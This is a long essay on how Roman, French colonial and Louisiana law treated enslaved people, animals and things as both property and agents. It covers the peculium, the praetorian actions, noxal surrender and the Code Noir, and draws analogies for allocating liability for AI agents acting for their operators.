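# Owned but answerable: how legal systems treated slaves, animals and things as both property and agents, and what this means for AI agents

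## What it means to be owned and answerable at once

Roger Taney, Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in *United States v. Amy* (1859) that a slave under American law at the time "is a person, and also property." The case was about an enslaved woman who had stolen a letter from the mail.

Other legal systems also gave some people, animals and things a dual status, treating them as somebody's property and also as able to act, or to answer for their acts. Roman masters owned slaves who ran businesses for them. Courts in the American South tried enslaved people for crimes and also treated them as goods in sales. Some animals stood trial, and English juries declared carts forfeit for crushing passers-by.

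A doctrinal strain arises where a rule that follows from property conflicts with one that follows from agency, the power to act. Courts usually resolve it with an exception or a fiction, which is a statement judges know to be untrue but treat as true for some purpose. According to *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law*, an older law-review sketch, a slave in early Roman law could acquire goods or a claim to payment for his master but could not make his master a debtor, even with the master's consent. This made some sense as a property rule, since owners expect to gain from what they own, but it worked badly for trade because a merchant who sold to a slave on credit had nobody to sue for the price. The magistrates who ran the Roman courts eventually found ways round the rule.

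### Property and persons

Ownership is a bundle of rights to use a thing, keep others away from it, sell it and take what it produces. The owner of an orchard owns its apples, and slaveholders used the same reasoning to claim the wages and children of the people they held. The law also treats harm to what is owned as a wrong against the owner. As Naffine (2003) points out in *Who are Law's Persons*, nobody can murder the family pet, but the person who kills it has damaged someone's property. Roman law similarly treated a blow to a slave as a wrong against the master.

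A legal person is anything the law recognises as holding rights or duties of its own. The philosopher John Dewey, quoted in *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), proposed that "person" in law should mean just a "right-and-duty-bearing unit", leaving out psychology and morals. Today, human beings are legal persons from birth. Companies are legal persons too, and *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) adds temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In the past, the law did not recognise every human being as a person.

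In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) sorts the usual views on how many rights or duties a legal person must have. Some theorists think that any single right or duty is enough. Others require both rights and duties. A New York court took this view in 2014 when it refused to recognise chimpanzees as legal persons because they cannot bear duties. The obvious objection is that babies cannot bear duties either. A third view, common in continental Europe, is that personhood is a general capacity to hold rights, which an entity must have before it can hold any particular right.

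An American court could hang a slave for murder, but no court would enforce his contracts. He was a legal person, just as his owner was, if having one legal duty is enough to make someone a person, but he was a thing if personhood requires a general capacity for rights. Neither label would have helped anyone predict how a judge would treat him.

Kurki argues that legal personhood has separable parts, including protection of life and body, owning property, suing, contracting and being liable for wrongs. A being can have some of these without the rest, and can be partly a person and partly a thing. American slaves before the Civil War were nonpersons for most purposes but persons for criminal liability, and they could appeal their convictions. Kurki also doubts that the strict split between persons and things comes from Roman law. The jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both headings, and the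 idea that nothing can be both seems to come from Renaissance and later scholars.

This approach gives up a clear border, as Kurki concedes, and some theorists would rather keep one. A blurred border seems accurate for dual status, but the two statuses can still conflict. A court can treat a man as a person in a criminal trial and as a thing in a separate debt sale without much difficulty, and still be stuck when a single case raises both statuses.

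Naffine notes that corporations, too, are both persons and property. Shareholders buy and sell companies, and companies sign contracts and pay fines. But a company has its own bank account, and whoever wins a judgment against it can collect from there. An enslaved person, an ox or a ship owned nothing in law, so any compensation had to come from someone else's money or from handing over or selling the person, animal or ship.

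Legal capacity is the power to do acts with legal effect in one's own name, such as contracting, owning or suing. Kurki complains that lawyers use the phrase in several senses, and that in the continental sense even an infant has capacity, because she can own a house while others manage it for her. For enslaved people, the more important issue was the power to act for themselves. A slave might negotiate better than the owner and still have no legal capacity, because capacity depends on whose acts the courts will enforce, not on skill.

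### Acting for someone else

Most people who act for others today are free, and the law of agency governs them. Under that law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, with authority to bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, requires both parties to consent. The principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so.

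A principal's instructions rarely cover every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon. It must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the employer picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The employer never mentioned price, and the assistant chooses a $150 courier, though other services would have cost $100 or $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money, because the test is what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. If so, the employer has to pay.

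Authority can also be apparent. If a shopkeeper puts someone behind the till, customers may assume he is allowed to sell, whatever the shopkeeper told him in private.

These rules protect third parties who deal with an agent. Desai and Riedl explain that without the rules, principals would keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and before long nobody would deal with an agent. A third party can also hold an agent personally to a contract if she concealed that she was acting for someone else.

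Slavery fits this scheme badly. Enslaved people did not consent, and *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law* calls what Roman slaves did on their masters' behalf "involuntary agency." The second protection fails too, because a contract is little use against someone who owns nothing and cannot be sued. A modern agent who cheats her principal risks losing her pay and being sued, but masters relied on other means of control, including violence.

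### Deals, wrongs and crimes

A contract creates duties that the parties chose and owe to each other. A civil wrong, which lawyers often call a "tort", is the breach of a duty that the law imposes whether or not anybody agreed to it, and the victim sues for money. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. The same event can involve all three. Suppose a bakery's drunk driver knocks down a cyclist and never delivers a wedding cake. The bakery has broken its contract with the couple, the cyclist has a claim for a civil wrong, and the state can prosecute the driver.

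The cyclist will probably sue the bakery as well, because the bakery has the money. Under vicarious liability, the law holds one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if that party was not at fault. The bakery must pay even if it chose and trained the driver with great care, because he was its employee and was doing its work.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. If a toaster's defective wiring burns the user's hand, the manufacturer has to pay under product liability law in many countries, even if nobody at the factory was careless. The injured person has to prove only the defect and the burn.

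Both kinds of liability can make a blameless person pay, but only vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer. The cyclist has to show that the driver drove badly, and the driver remains liable alongside the bakery. The toaster case requires no proof of wrongdoing. If a slave burned down a neighbour's barn, making the owner answer for the slave's wrong meant accepting that the slave could do wrong, and so had a will and a duty to obey the law. An owner who wanted to avoid that admission could compare the fire to damage by a runaway horse, but where the law made owners pay for such damage, that owner would still be liable.

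Criminal punishment creates a different difficulty because it is supposed to fall on the offender personally. A slave who cannot own money cannot pay a fine, and if the state imprisons or executes a slave, an owner who did nothing wrong loses labour or capital.

### Enslaved people, animals and things

Dual status covers two situations that have little in common apart from the legal form. In one, enslaved people planned, bargained, refused, stole and ran away, and everyone who dealt with them knew it, including the owners, who profited from their skill and judgement. Judges could deny them rights but could not run a legal system on the assumption that enslaved people had no minds. So the law recognised their agency at particular points, usually where it suited owners or the state, and ignored it elsewhere. Because the legal treatment varied while the people stayed the same, any likeness to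 other cases is a likeness between rules. Chesterman calls the analogy between emancipation and legal recognition for machines "perilous", because equating AI with oppressed human beings risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved.

Carts and ships have no intentions, so a court that condemned one was imputing guilt to something with no agency. Some of this may have been superstition, but a lawsuit against a thing can also be a practical way to reach people and their money.

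In *The Aalesund*, an 1877 American case in OpenJurist's *1 F. Cas*, a collection of early federal decisions, the defendant was a ship, but the judge's argument was about the duty of its master. A dock worker was unloading the ship when a rope that held up the tackle broke, threw him down and seriously injured him. He sued the ship through an action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing. The master had rigged the rope expecting to unload the cargo himself, and the court decided that putting up an imperfect rope was not the kind of failure in fitting out the ship that would give the worker a claim "against her". One case can't settle what all such suits were for, but it is a reason not to assume that judges believed ships could be guilty.

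Animals lie between the two. An ox moves by itself, wants things and learns from a beating, so it can do harm in a fuller sense than a cart can, but it can't understand a statute or make a promise. Modern Western law partly reflects this. Kurki observes that welfare statutes protect animals from certain kinds of cruelty, but an animal can't be a party to a contract or, as a rule, to a lawsuit.

The distinction matters for punishment. An enslaved person could understand what the law demanded, however unjust the demand, so the threat of punishment could influence them. A pig could at most learn to avoid something painful. Destroying a cart can affect behaviour only through its owner, who would rather not lose another one.

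### Four questions

A legal system that gives anything a dual status has to settle four matters:

1. Whom do its deals bind?
2. Who pays for the harm it does?
3. Whom does the state punish?
4. Who owns what it earns?

A free adult acting on her own account owes what she agreed to, pays for any harm she causes, suffers any punishment and keeps what she earns. A company does the same, although there are limits to how it can be punished. For a hammer, the questions about deals and punishment don't arise.

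When something is both property and an agent, the answers to these questions can point to different parties. Ownership gives a quick answer to the fourth question, because the owner takes what the property earns. Fairness to outsiders suggests that the owner should also pay for the debts and the damage, but an owner who pays for all of them can lose far more than the slave or the ox was worth, so owners had good reason to ask for a limit. Punishment, however, is a reason to hold whoever did the act responsible. The questions also matter more in some cases than in others. Questions about contracts don't arise for a cart, but a slave in charge of a shop might make dozens of contracts in a day.

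An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying or negotiating, without approval of each step. It acts for its operator, the person or company that uses it. An agent can agree to a price or cause a loss, but it has no money or legal standing of its own, so courts have to decide who bears the debt, the damage and any punishment, and who keeps the profit.

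## Slaves who ran businesses in Rome

Enslaved people in Rome kept shops, lent money, sold cloth from door to door and commanded ships. The legal texts mention a man who ran an oil business at Arles, another who delivered bread for a baker, and women who traded as weavers and tailors. Their earnings belonged to their owners, and Roman lawyers spent centuries working out what the owners should owe in return.

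Most of the evidence comes from Roman lawyers. Gaius described the rules in a textbook of about 161 CE. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian issued the *Institutes*, a new textbook, and the *Digest*, a large collection of extracts from earlier jurists such as Ulpian, Paul and Julian. These writers wanted to know who had to pay, so they seldom recorded what a shop or a sum of money meant to the enslaved person who managed it.

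### Why traders needed someone to sue

Whatever a slave acquired belonged to his master, but the slave could not put the master in debt. So a supplier who sold oil to a slave on credit for 60 gold coins had nobody to sue, even if the slave resold it for 80 and the master kept the money. Ulpian wrote, "A slave cannot owe anything, nor can anything be due to a slave" (*The Digest or Pandects*, translated by Scott, 1932).

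This hurt masters too, as Richard Gamauf points out in a chapter of Schermaier's *The Position of Roman Slaves* (2023). Suppliers had little reason to give credit to even an able slave, so the master had to do the business in person.

Between the third and first centuries BCE the praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil justice, gave creditors a set of legal actions against the master. Ulpian, in Scott's translation, thought this fair because people who profit from what their managers do should be bound by the managers' contracts. The praetors kept the old rule and created the new actions through the written instructions that a judge received for each case. One action concerned the peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage as if it were the slave's own. Gamauf explains that if a supplier used this action to sue for the price of his oil, the instructions named the slave as the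 buyer, required the judge to treat him "as if he were free", and limited what the master had to pay.

Gaius's *Fourth Commentary* and Justinian's textbook, which Moyle (1913) translated as *The Institutes of Justinian*, both describe six legal actions. The same rules covered sons and daughters under their father's authority, who, like slaves, owned nothing.

| Action | What the creditor had to show | What the master owed |
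|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* (by order) | The master authorised the deal | The whole debt |
| *Exercitoria* (ships) | The master put the slave in command of a ship, and the deal concerned the ship | The whole debt |
| *Institoria* (managers) | The master put the slave in charge of a business, and the deal concerned the business | The whole debt |
| *De peculio* (the fund) | The slave made the deal and had a peculium | Up to the value of the peculium, after debts to the master |
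| *De in rem verso* (benefit) | The master's property gained from the deal | Up to the value of the gain |
| *Tributoria* (sharing out) | The master knew that the slave was trading with the peculium, and gave the creditor too little | The rest of the creditor's proportionate share |

### Orders, ships and shops

A master who told someone to do business with his slave owed the whole of any resulting debt. Gaius explains, in the translation that the Ames Foundation reproduces, that the other party "gives credit to the father or master". The order could come in a letter or through a messenger, and could be very general. Ulpian gives the example, in Scott's translation, of a master who announces, "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk." The master could withdraw the order until the debt arose. If he approved a deal afterwards, he was liable as though he had ordered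 it.

Roman law had a separate rule for ships because someone who sold supplies or lent money in a port often had no time to find out who the captain was. The *actio exercitoria* made whoever took the ship's profits liable for the captain's contracts, but only those within the job the captain had been appointed to do. An owner who had appointed a captain to carry vegetables or hemp did not have to honour a contract to carry marble.

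Lenders had to take some care as well. The jurist Africanus, in Scott's translation, held that a lender did not have to prove that the captain had spent the money on repairs. But the ship had to need repairs at the time of the loan, and the lender could not recover the full amount if he had lent far more than the repairs required. Africanus also raised the case of someone who lends money for a sail on an island where nobody could buy one. If the captain borrowed honestly for the ship and then kept the money, the owner paid, since he had chosen the captain.

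The *actio institoria* dealt with shops and other businesses in much the same way. A manager whose job was to buy goods did not bind the master by selling them. A master who wanted nobody to deal with a particular slave could put up a notice. According to Ulpian, it had to hang somewhere conspicuous, be plain enough to read from the ground, and be written in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed the notice, the master was liable again.

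The legal actions for ships and shops applied whether the captain or manager was the master's own slave, somebody else's slave or a free man. Much like a modern principal, the master owed the debt because he had given someone the job. He could lose far more than he had put into the business.

### What the peculium held and who could reach it

A master who had given no orders and appointed nobody could still be liable through the peculium. The jurist Tubero, writing in the last years of the Republic, defined it as what a slave keeps, with the master's permission, in an account separate from the master's, less anything the slave owes him. Ulpian wrote that it could include land, goods, claims against debtors, and other slaves, who might have a peculium of their own. All of it remained the master's property, and he could take it back.

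Enslaved people had their own reasons for wanting a peculium, a fund granted by their master. Gamauf, drawing on work by the historian Ulrike Roth, stresses that it gave them better access to food and clothing and could determine whether they survived. Some hoped to use it to buy their freedom. Masters also used the fund to control them, since they could take it back.

To use the *actio de peculio*, a creditor had to prove a deal that would have been binding if the slave had been free, and a large enough balance in the slave's fund (the *peculium*) at the time of judgment. He could win even if the master had not known about the deal or had forbidden it. Paul discusses a shop sign that reads, in Scott's translation, "I forbid any business to be transacted with my slave Januarius." He says the sign protected the master from the *actio institoria* but not from the *actio de peculio*. If a master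 emptied the fund to cheat creditors, the judge counted what he had taken as still there.

The claim *de in rem verso* made the master liable for whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit. In the *Fourth Commentary*, Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows ten from Titius, pays five to the master's creditor, and spends the rest in some other way. The master owes the first five in full, but owes the other five only up to the value of the slave's peculium. Judges followed the same order, looking for a benefit to the master before they valued the peculium.

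Deciding what counted as a benefit took some judgement. Propping up a house about to fall down counted, and so did grain for the household, even if it later burned in the granary. Ornamental stucco did not count unless the master had agreed to it, though Ulpian would let the lender remove it if this did not damage the house. If a slave borrowed money to buy his freedom, the master counted as enriched only to the extent that the price exceeded the slave's value, presumably because he had given up the slave in exchange.

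The *actio tributoria* applied if the master knew that a slave was trading with the peculium and did not object. The master then had to divide the stock and takings among the creditors in proportion to their claims, and take his own share on the same terms. A creditor who received too little could sue him for the difference. The division covered only the assets of that trade. Ulpian would even have separated two shops in the same line of business, one in the Bucinum district and one across the Tiber, so that the creditors of one did not collect from the stock of the other.

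### Three creditors and one fund

Suppose an enslaved man has a fund of 100 gold coins, all invested in his oil trade. He owes his master 40 and two suppliers 60 each, a total of 160.

If the suppliers sue on the peculium, the master takes his 40 first. Ulpian justified this with a fiction. In Scott's translation, the master "is presumed to have been more diligent" than the other creditors and to have already proceeded against his slave. All of the remaining 60 goes to the supplier who obtains judgment first, even if the other sued earlier, as Gaius explains in the *Digest*. The other supplier gets nothing unless the peculium grows again.

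If the master knew about the oil trade, the suppliers can insist on a share of the 100. It covers 62.5 per cent of the claims, so the master receives 25 and each supplier 37.5. In the part of the *Digest* on this action that Scott translates, Paul says that it makes no difference when a creditor comes forward. Julian gives a similar example, in which goods worth 30 were available, the master was owed 15, and two other creditors had lent 30 between them. The master kept 15 and left the other two to divide the rest. He should have taken 10 and given them 10 each, so he had to hand over another 5.

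A supplier who expected to recover first would prefer to sue on the peculium, for 60 instead of 37.5. The slower one would rather share under the *actio tributoria*. The choice also depended on how much of the peculium was in the trade, because the *actio tributoria* divided only that part. If Stichus had put only 40 of his 100 into oil and lent out the rest, each supplier would get 15. For this reason, Gaius thought the action on the peculium was usually the better choice. A creditor had to choose one action for each claim.

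The master in this example loses 15 coins because he knew what Stichus was doing. The rule therefore gave owners a reason not to look closely at their slaves' business.

### Debts that no court would enforce

The master's 40 reduced what Stichus's suppliers could collect, just as a real debt would have done, although it was not a debt in the ordinary sense. Gaius and Justinian's *Institutes* both say that no obligation could exist between a master and his own slave, and Moyle's translation adds that neither could sue the other over a wrong, even after the slave became free.

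The jurists knew they were using the word "debt" loosely when they applied it to slaves. Ulpian wrote that lawyers who spoke of a slave's debts were "indicating a fact", not describing an obligation in civil law. Papinian wrote of a "natural obligation" that even a slave could incur. In Scott's translation, Pomponius also applies the ordinary rules for enforceable debts to these unenforceable ones. If a master wrote in his accounts that he owed his slave money, the entry created no debt unless he had borrowed something or had some other real reason for owing it.

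The accounting rules still favoured the master. If the slave stole from him, the loss was deducted from the peculium, but the slave got no credit when the master injured him or stole from him. The master could also deduct damages he paid for the slave's wrongs, though not if he handed the slave over instead of paying (noxal surrender).

Under these rules the master owned the peculium and was also one of its creditors. He could also be its debtor, because if the slave had spent money on the master's business, the master's debt to him counted as part of the peculium. A person cannot owe money to himself, so the jurists had to treat the peculium almost as a separate being. Papirius Fronto compared it to a man, since it is born, grows, shrinks and dies. Buckland's chapter *The Slave as Man* (1908) makes a similar point in legal terms when it says that the liability is "in a sense" that of the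 peculium and not of the master. But creditors still had to sue the master, because neither the peculium nor the slave could appear in court.

A slave's peculium, the fund he managed, could include other slaves. Africanus imagines that Stichus has another slave, Pamphilus, in his peculium. Pamphilus is worth ten and owes the master five. Someone sues on Stichus's peculium, and the judge has to decide whether Pamphilus adds ten to it or only five. In Scott's translation, Africanus answered ten, because Pamphilus's debt could come only out of Pamphilus's own peculium, and nobody can be part of his own peculium. The calculation treated Pamphilus as both property and a debtor. This seems to strain the legal doctrine, although the legal historian Pelloso denies there was any paradox.

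### Whether the master knew what the slave knew

A similar difficulty was whether to count a slave's knowledge as his owner's. Someone who sends others out to do his business should not gain by staying ignorant of what they learn, which is a reason to count their knowledge as his. But owning something does not normally give the owner knowledge, so a farmer does not know what his ox has seen just because he owns it.

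Ulpian and Pomponius had no doubt that an agent's knowledge and bad faith counted against the principal. But in the next case in Scott's translation, they did not attribute a slave's knowledge to his master. A slave has another slave in his peculium, and this second slave goes into trade. If the master knows about the trade, he has to share with the other creditors. If only the first slave knows, the master keeps his priority and deducts in full what the trader owes him, but he cannot deduct what the trader owes the first slave. Each of them therefore lost his priority through his own knowledge.

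A manager's dishonesty counted against his master. If the manager took down the notice that told customers not to deal with him, meaning to deceive them, the master was liable to anyone who was not part of the deception. But a shipowner was not liable for a captain's loan if the captain had intended to cheat the lender from the start and had never said that the loan was for the ship.

These passages fit together fairly well if a master was liable for people because he had appointed them to deal with the public, not simply because he owned them. The jurists do not say this, though, and they were unsure how far a master's knowledge should make him liable. When a slave ran a ship on his own account, the master was liable in full if he had consented, had to share if he merely knew, and was liable only on the peculium if he knew nothing. Ulpian called the middle case doubtful, but decided it was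 safer to keep to the wording of the praetor's edict than to treat knowledge as consent.

### Which kind of liability came first

The praetors may have introduced either full or limited liability first, and the order affects how we interpret the scheme. If full liability came first, masters initially answered only for deals that they had ordered or put someone in charge of. The action on the peculium would then have extended their liability to other deals, but capped it to keep it bearable. If the action on the peculium came first, the praetors later removed the cap for masters who had been more closely involved.

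The surviving texts offer little evidence of whether full liability or liability limited to the peculium came first. Gaius starts with the actions for the whole debt, but he was arranging a textbook, so his order may not be chronological. The jurist Servius, who died in 43 BCE, commented both on managers who made their principals fully liable and on deductions from a peculium, so both kinds of liability must have existed by then.

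### How close it came to limited liability

A man named Callistus had made a contract with a slave, and the slave's owner refused to pay more than the peculium held. In about 222 Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue the owner for the rest. Zwalve, in *Callistus's Case*, regards this as the central question of modern business law, although Rome had nothing resembling company law.

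*Depersonalization of business in ancient Rome* (2011), by Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, draws a much closer comparison with the modern corporation. An earlier version, *Early elements of the corporate form*, argues that a business run by a slave had all of a modern corporation's distinctive features, including limited liability and "entity shielding", which protects a firm's assets from its owners' private creditors. They observe that Roman law arrived at limited liability by an unusual route. A company's shareholders are protected from debts that business partners would have to pay in full, whereas a Roman master began by owing nothing and became liable up to the value of the slave's fund, the peculium. This cap also interests the writers who now propose a "digital peculium" for AI agents.

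Hansmann and colleagues disagree in *Incomplete Organizations*. They argue that a business is a legal entity only if its creditors have the first claim on its assets, and a peculium's creditors did not. The example of Stichus supports this, because his master took 40 of the 100 coins before either supplier received anything. Shareholders in a modern company are paid only after its creditors, and a shareholder who has also lent to the company usually ranks no higher than its other lenders. The *actio tributoria* came closer to this arrangement, but it applied only if the master knew about the trade.

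A master could also easily lose the cap on his liability. If he appointed a slave to manage his shop, he owed the shop's debts in full, so he kept the cap only by staying out of the business. A modern shareholder, by contrast, can help choose a company's directors and keep limited liability. Because of these differences, the peculium looks more like a limit on the owner's losses than like a company.

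The peculium, the fund that limited the master's liability, was unreliable security for creditors. The master could withdraw it unless he did so to cheat them, and they had only a year to sue him on it after the slave died or was sold or freed. If several investors owned a slave together, a creditor could sue any one of them for the whole claim on the peculium, leaving him to recover the others' shares. Andreas Fleckner, in an abstract on Legal History Blog (2014), names instability as a key reason why neither this form nor the Roman partnerships led to larger firms with publicly traded shares. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, likewise find mostly small and medium-sized businesses, which they attribute to governance problems and limited access to credit.

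Rome had one true business entity by Hansmann's test, the *societas publicanorum*, but its use was generally limited to firms that provided services for the state. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that aristocrats looked down on commerce and that emperors were wary of strong organisations outside the state. The Roman family, itself a durable legal entity, already met many of the needs a company would have served.

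## Paying for a slave's wrong or handing over the slave: Rome, the Code Noir and Louisiana

The legal actions that Roman traders used against masters dealt with contracts. When a slave burned down someone's barn, the barn's owner had no contract to rely on, so he brought a noxal action against the slave's master. If the master lost, he could pay the damages or hand over the slave (noxal surrender). Gaius, in Scott's translation of the *Digest*, describes noxal surrender as avoiding payment "by the surrender of the body of him who committed the offence."

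*Delicts by Slaves* (Buckland, 1908) traces the master's choice between paying and surrendering the slave back to private revenge. At first, victims received money only if both sides agreed to it in place of vengeance. Later, victims had a right to the money unless the master surrendered the slave, and some jurists came to see payment as the master's main obligation. By then, surrender served to compensate the victim rather than to allow revenge.

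### Pay or hand over

The victim sued whoever had the slave in his power at the time of the lawsuit, normally the owner. An owner who did not want to defend the case had to give up the slave. An owner who defended it and lost had to either pay or give up the slave. If the owner denied having the slave, the victim could demand that he swear to it or insist on a trial in which he could not give up the slave instead of paying, which made lying risky.

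Ulpian thought an owner who had not known about the offence should have to give up nothing more than the slave. An owner who had known and could have stopped it owed full damages, because the law treated the act as his own.

Suppose a slave burns a neighbour's goods worth 100 gold coins without his owner's knowledge. If the slave is worth 60, the owner loses less by handing him over, and the neighbour is left 40 short. If the slave is worth 150, the owner loses less by paying the 100 and keeping him. The owner therefore loses the smaller of the damage and the slave's value. But an owner who watched the fire start and chose not to stop it owes the full 100, whatever the slave is worth.

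If a slave had wronged several people, an owner who surrendered him gave him to whoever obtained judgment first, and the other victims could not enforce their judgments. If the slave died before the trial had formally begun, the owner owed nothing. The jurists discuss these rules as a matter between owners and victims, but surrender also put the enslaved person in the power of somebody who blamed him for a loss.

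### Slaves who obeyed unlawful orders

Masters expected their slaves to obey, but the law of wrongs was based on the assumption that whoever did an act could have chosen not to do it. The two conflicted when a master ordered his slave to do something unlawful.

When an owner knew about a slave's wrong, the jurist Celsus thought liability depended on which statute the victim relied on. Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's oldest code of law, the victim still brought a noxal action, so the offence counted as the slave's. Celsus explained that slaves were expected under this law to disobey an order to do wrong. Under the Lex Aquilia, a later statute on unlawful damage, he held the owner directly liable and the slave innocent, because a slave who obeyed such an order "would have been put to death if he had not done so" (Scott's translation).

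Julian disagreed with Celsus, and thought that the direct claim against the master added to the master's liability but did not excuse the slave, so the victim could also bring a noxal action. The disagreement mattered most if the slave later got a new owner or became free. If the slave had done nothing wrong, the victim could sue only the master who had owned him at the time.

Ulpian sided with Julian. He conceded that a master's order might excuse a slave, but asked how a master's mere failure to stop him could. Paul also thought it unjust to let the slave's malice go unpunished, though he allowed the victim to collect only one of the two penalties. Julian's rule protected victims better because it gave them a second person to sue, but it also meant that a freed slave could have to pay for something he had done under threat of death.

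Orders could also come from another enslaved person. Paul imagines a slave who captains a ship and has a slave of his own among the sailors. If the sailor causes damage, the master can surrender him as part of the captain's peculium. But if the captain ordered the damage or knowingly allowed it, the victim sues the master on account of the captain instead. Paul treats the captain's knowledge much like an owner's, even though in law the captain did not own the sailor or anything else.

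### What counted as knowledge

Ulpian and Paul both took an owner's "knowledge" to mean that he could have prevented the wrong and did not. Paul gives the example of a master who sees his slave do harm on the far side of a river, against the master's will. The master knows what is happening but can't stop it, so he keeps the right to surrender the slave.

The master also had to own the slave at the time of the offence. Someone who watched another man's slave commit an offence and later bought the slave could still surrender him, because the buyer had no power over the slave when it happened.

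A victim took some risk by alleging that the owner had known of the wrong. If he sued for full damages without mentioning surrender and failed to prove this, he could not sue again to obtain the slave. But he could change to a noxal claim while the first trial was still going on.

### When two people owned the slave

The rule was harder to apply when a slave had two owners and only one of them knew about the wrong. Ulpian let the victim sue either owner. The one who knew had to pay in full, but the other could surrender the slave instead.

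Suppose that two people own the slave in the earlier example equally, that he is worth 60, and that only one of them knew about the fire. If the victim sues the owner who didn't know and receives the slave, the victim is still 40 short. Paul thought it unjust for the owner who knew to escape through the surrender of a "worthless slave", so he let the victim sue that owner for the remaining 40.

The owners then had to settle accounts with each other. In one passage Paul says that an owner who knew of the wrong can recover nothing from his partner, because that owner deserved the penalty. In another, Paul lets such an owner recover a share of the slave's value, but not of the whole payment. If two equal partners owned a slave worth 60, the one who had paid 100 could therefore claim 30, not 50. An owner who had ordered the wrong could claim nothing.

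A co-owner who lost the case could not escape liability by handing over only his share in the slave. He had to surrender the whole slave or pay in full, and could then claim against his partner. Before the trial formally began, however, he could give the victim his share and drop out of the case. The victim then owned part of the slave, and one co-owner could not bring a noxal action against another, so Ulpian let him use the action for dividing common property instead.

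### Liability that followed the slave

The victim of a slave's wrong sued the slave's current owner, even if that owner had bought or inherited him long after the offence. If the slave had since been freed, he was liable himself. Liability for harm done by an animal also passed to its new owner.

Conversely, according to Justinian's *Institutes*, if a free man did wrong and then became someone's slave, the victim could bring a noxal action against the new master.

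A buyer could therefore have to pay damages or hand over the slave for a wrong the slave had committed before the sale. A seller who had known about the offence and could have prevented it also remained liable, although Pomponius held that the victim could no longer sue the seller after suing the buyer.

The rule makes sense for property if the claim is a burden on the slave, like a mortgage on a house. But a freed slave had to answer for what he had done while enslaved, and a house cannot take over its own mortgage. The wrong was therefore the slave's all along, and slavery determined only whom the victim could sue.

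If a slave stole from someone who then bought him before suing, the buyer lost the right to sue for the theft, even if he later resold the slave.

### The Code Noir

In March 1685 Louis XIV issued the *Edit du roi touchant la police des îles de l'Amérique Françoise*, the law on slavery in the French Caribbean usually known as the Code Noir. A version for Louisiana followed in 1724. *The Code Noir of 1724* (Palmer, 2019) prints the French text of the Louisiana law beside an English translation. The two laws are almost the same on the points below.

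| 1685 | 1724 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 44 | Art. 40 | Slaves are movable property, and heirs divide them equally |
| Art. 28 | Art. 22 | Slaves own nothing, and their promises are void |
| Art. 29 | Art. 23 | Masters are liable for certain deals that their slaves make |
| Art. 31 | Art. 25 | Slaves cannot sue or defend a civil lawsuit |
| Art. 32 | Art. 26 | The state can prosecute slaves without involving their masters |
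| Art. 37 | Art. 31 | Masters repair the harm their slaves do or abandon the slave |
| Art. 40 | Art. 36 | In some cases the master receives the price of an executed slave |

Historians disagree about how much the drafters of the Code Noir took from Roman law, but article 29 looks very Roman. It closely follows the praetors' rules on orders, shops, benefit to the master and the peculium, including the rule that a master who had let his slave trade in goods had to share those goods with the other creditors.

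If an enslaved man on Martinique stole a horse, the horse's owner could not sue him, because article 31 of the Code Noir kept slaves out of the civil courts. The state could prosecute him, and article 32 gave him the same procedure as a free person, including an appeal to the colony's Sovereign Council. Article 35 allowed corporal punishment or death for the theft.

The slave's master had to compensate the victim as well, unless he preferred to hand over the slave. He had three days from the judgment to decide, and then lost the option of surrender. The *Digest* title on noxal actions contains no such time limit. Article 37 also did not distinguish between masters who had known about a wrong and those who had not. Permission did matter under article 17, which required a master who allowed gatherings of other people's slaves to pay for all the damage the gatherings caused to his neighbours,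 without the option of surrender.

The article on executions protected masters from financial loss. If a slave was sentenced to death after being reported by his master, and the master had no part in the crime, two leading residents valued the slave before the execution. The master then received that sum, which the authorities raised through a levy on every taxable slave in the colony. The National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)* has the master paying the price, but the French text reads *payé au maître*, "paid to the master".

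The edict gives no reason for this payment, but it probably encouraged masters to report serious crimes they might otherwise have hidden to avoid losing a valuable worker. Roman noxal surrender made the owner bear a loss, up to the slave's value, for a wrong he knew nothing about, whereas Article 40 spread the loss among slaveholders when the state executed the slave.

Many people in France think of the Code Noir as the law that reduced enslaved people to things. According to *Le Code Noir fait de l'esclave une chose*, most historians and legal historians take a more moderate view. The Code's text partly supports them, since it let slaves complain to the royal prosecutor about neglect or cruelty and required officials to prosecute masters who killed them. But according to the notes to the *Edit du roi*, masters went unpunished in practice. In the criminal courts, however, the law did recognise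 enslaved people as persons, in order to whip, brand or execute them.

### From the Code Noir to Louisiana's Civil Code

Louisiana kept the master's liability after it became part of the United States, and its judges had to work out how a slave's criminal trial related to a civil claim against the owner. The Supreme Court of Louisiana faced this question in *Steel v. Cazeaux* (1820). Steel claimed that Cazeaux's slave Burton had killed Steel's slave. A criminal court had already convicted Burton, and Steel produced the record as proof.

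The court refused to accept it. Cazeaux had not been a party to the criminal trial, and the conviction might have rested on testimony from slaves, which courts did not allow against free people. Steel therefore could not use the conviction to make Cazeaux pay as Burton's owner. Cazeaux had also admitted that he believed Burton was the killer, adding, according to Steel's lawyer, that it was hard for Steel to lose his "boy" and equally hard for Cazeaux to give up his own. The judges thought this too vague to count as proof and decided against Steel, though they later granted him a rehearing.

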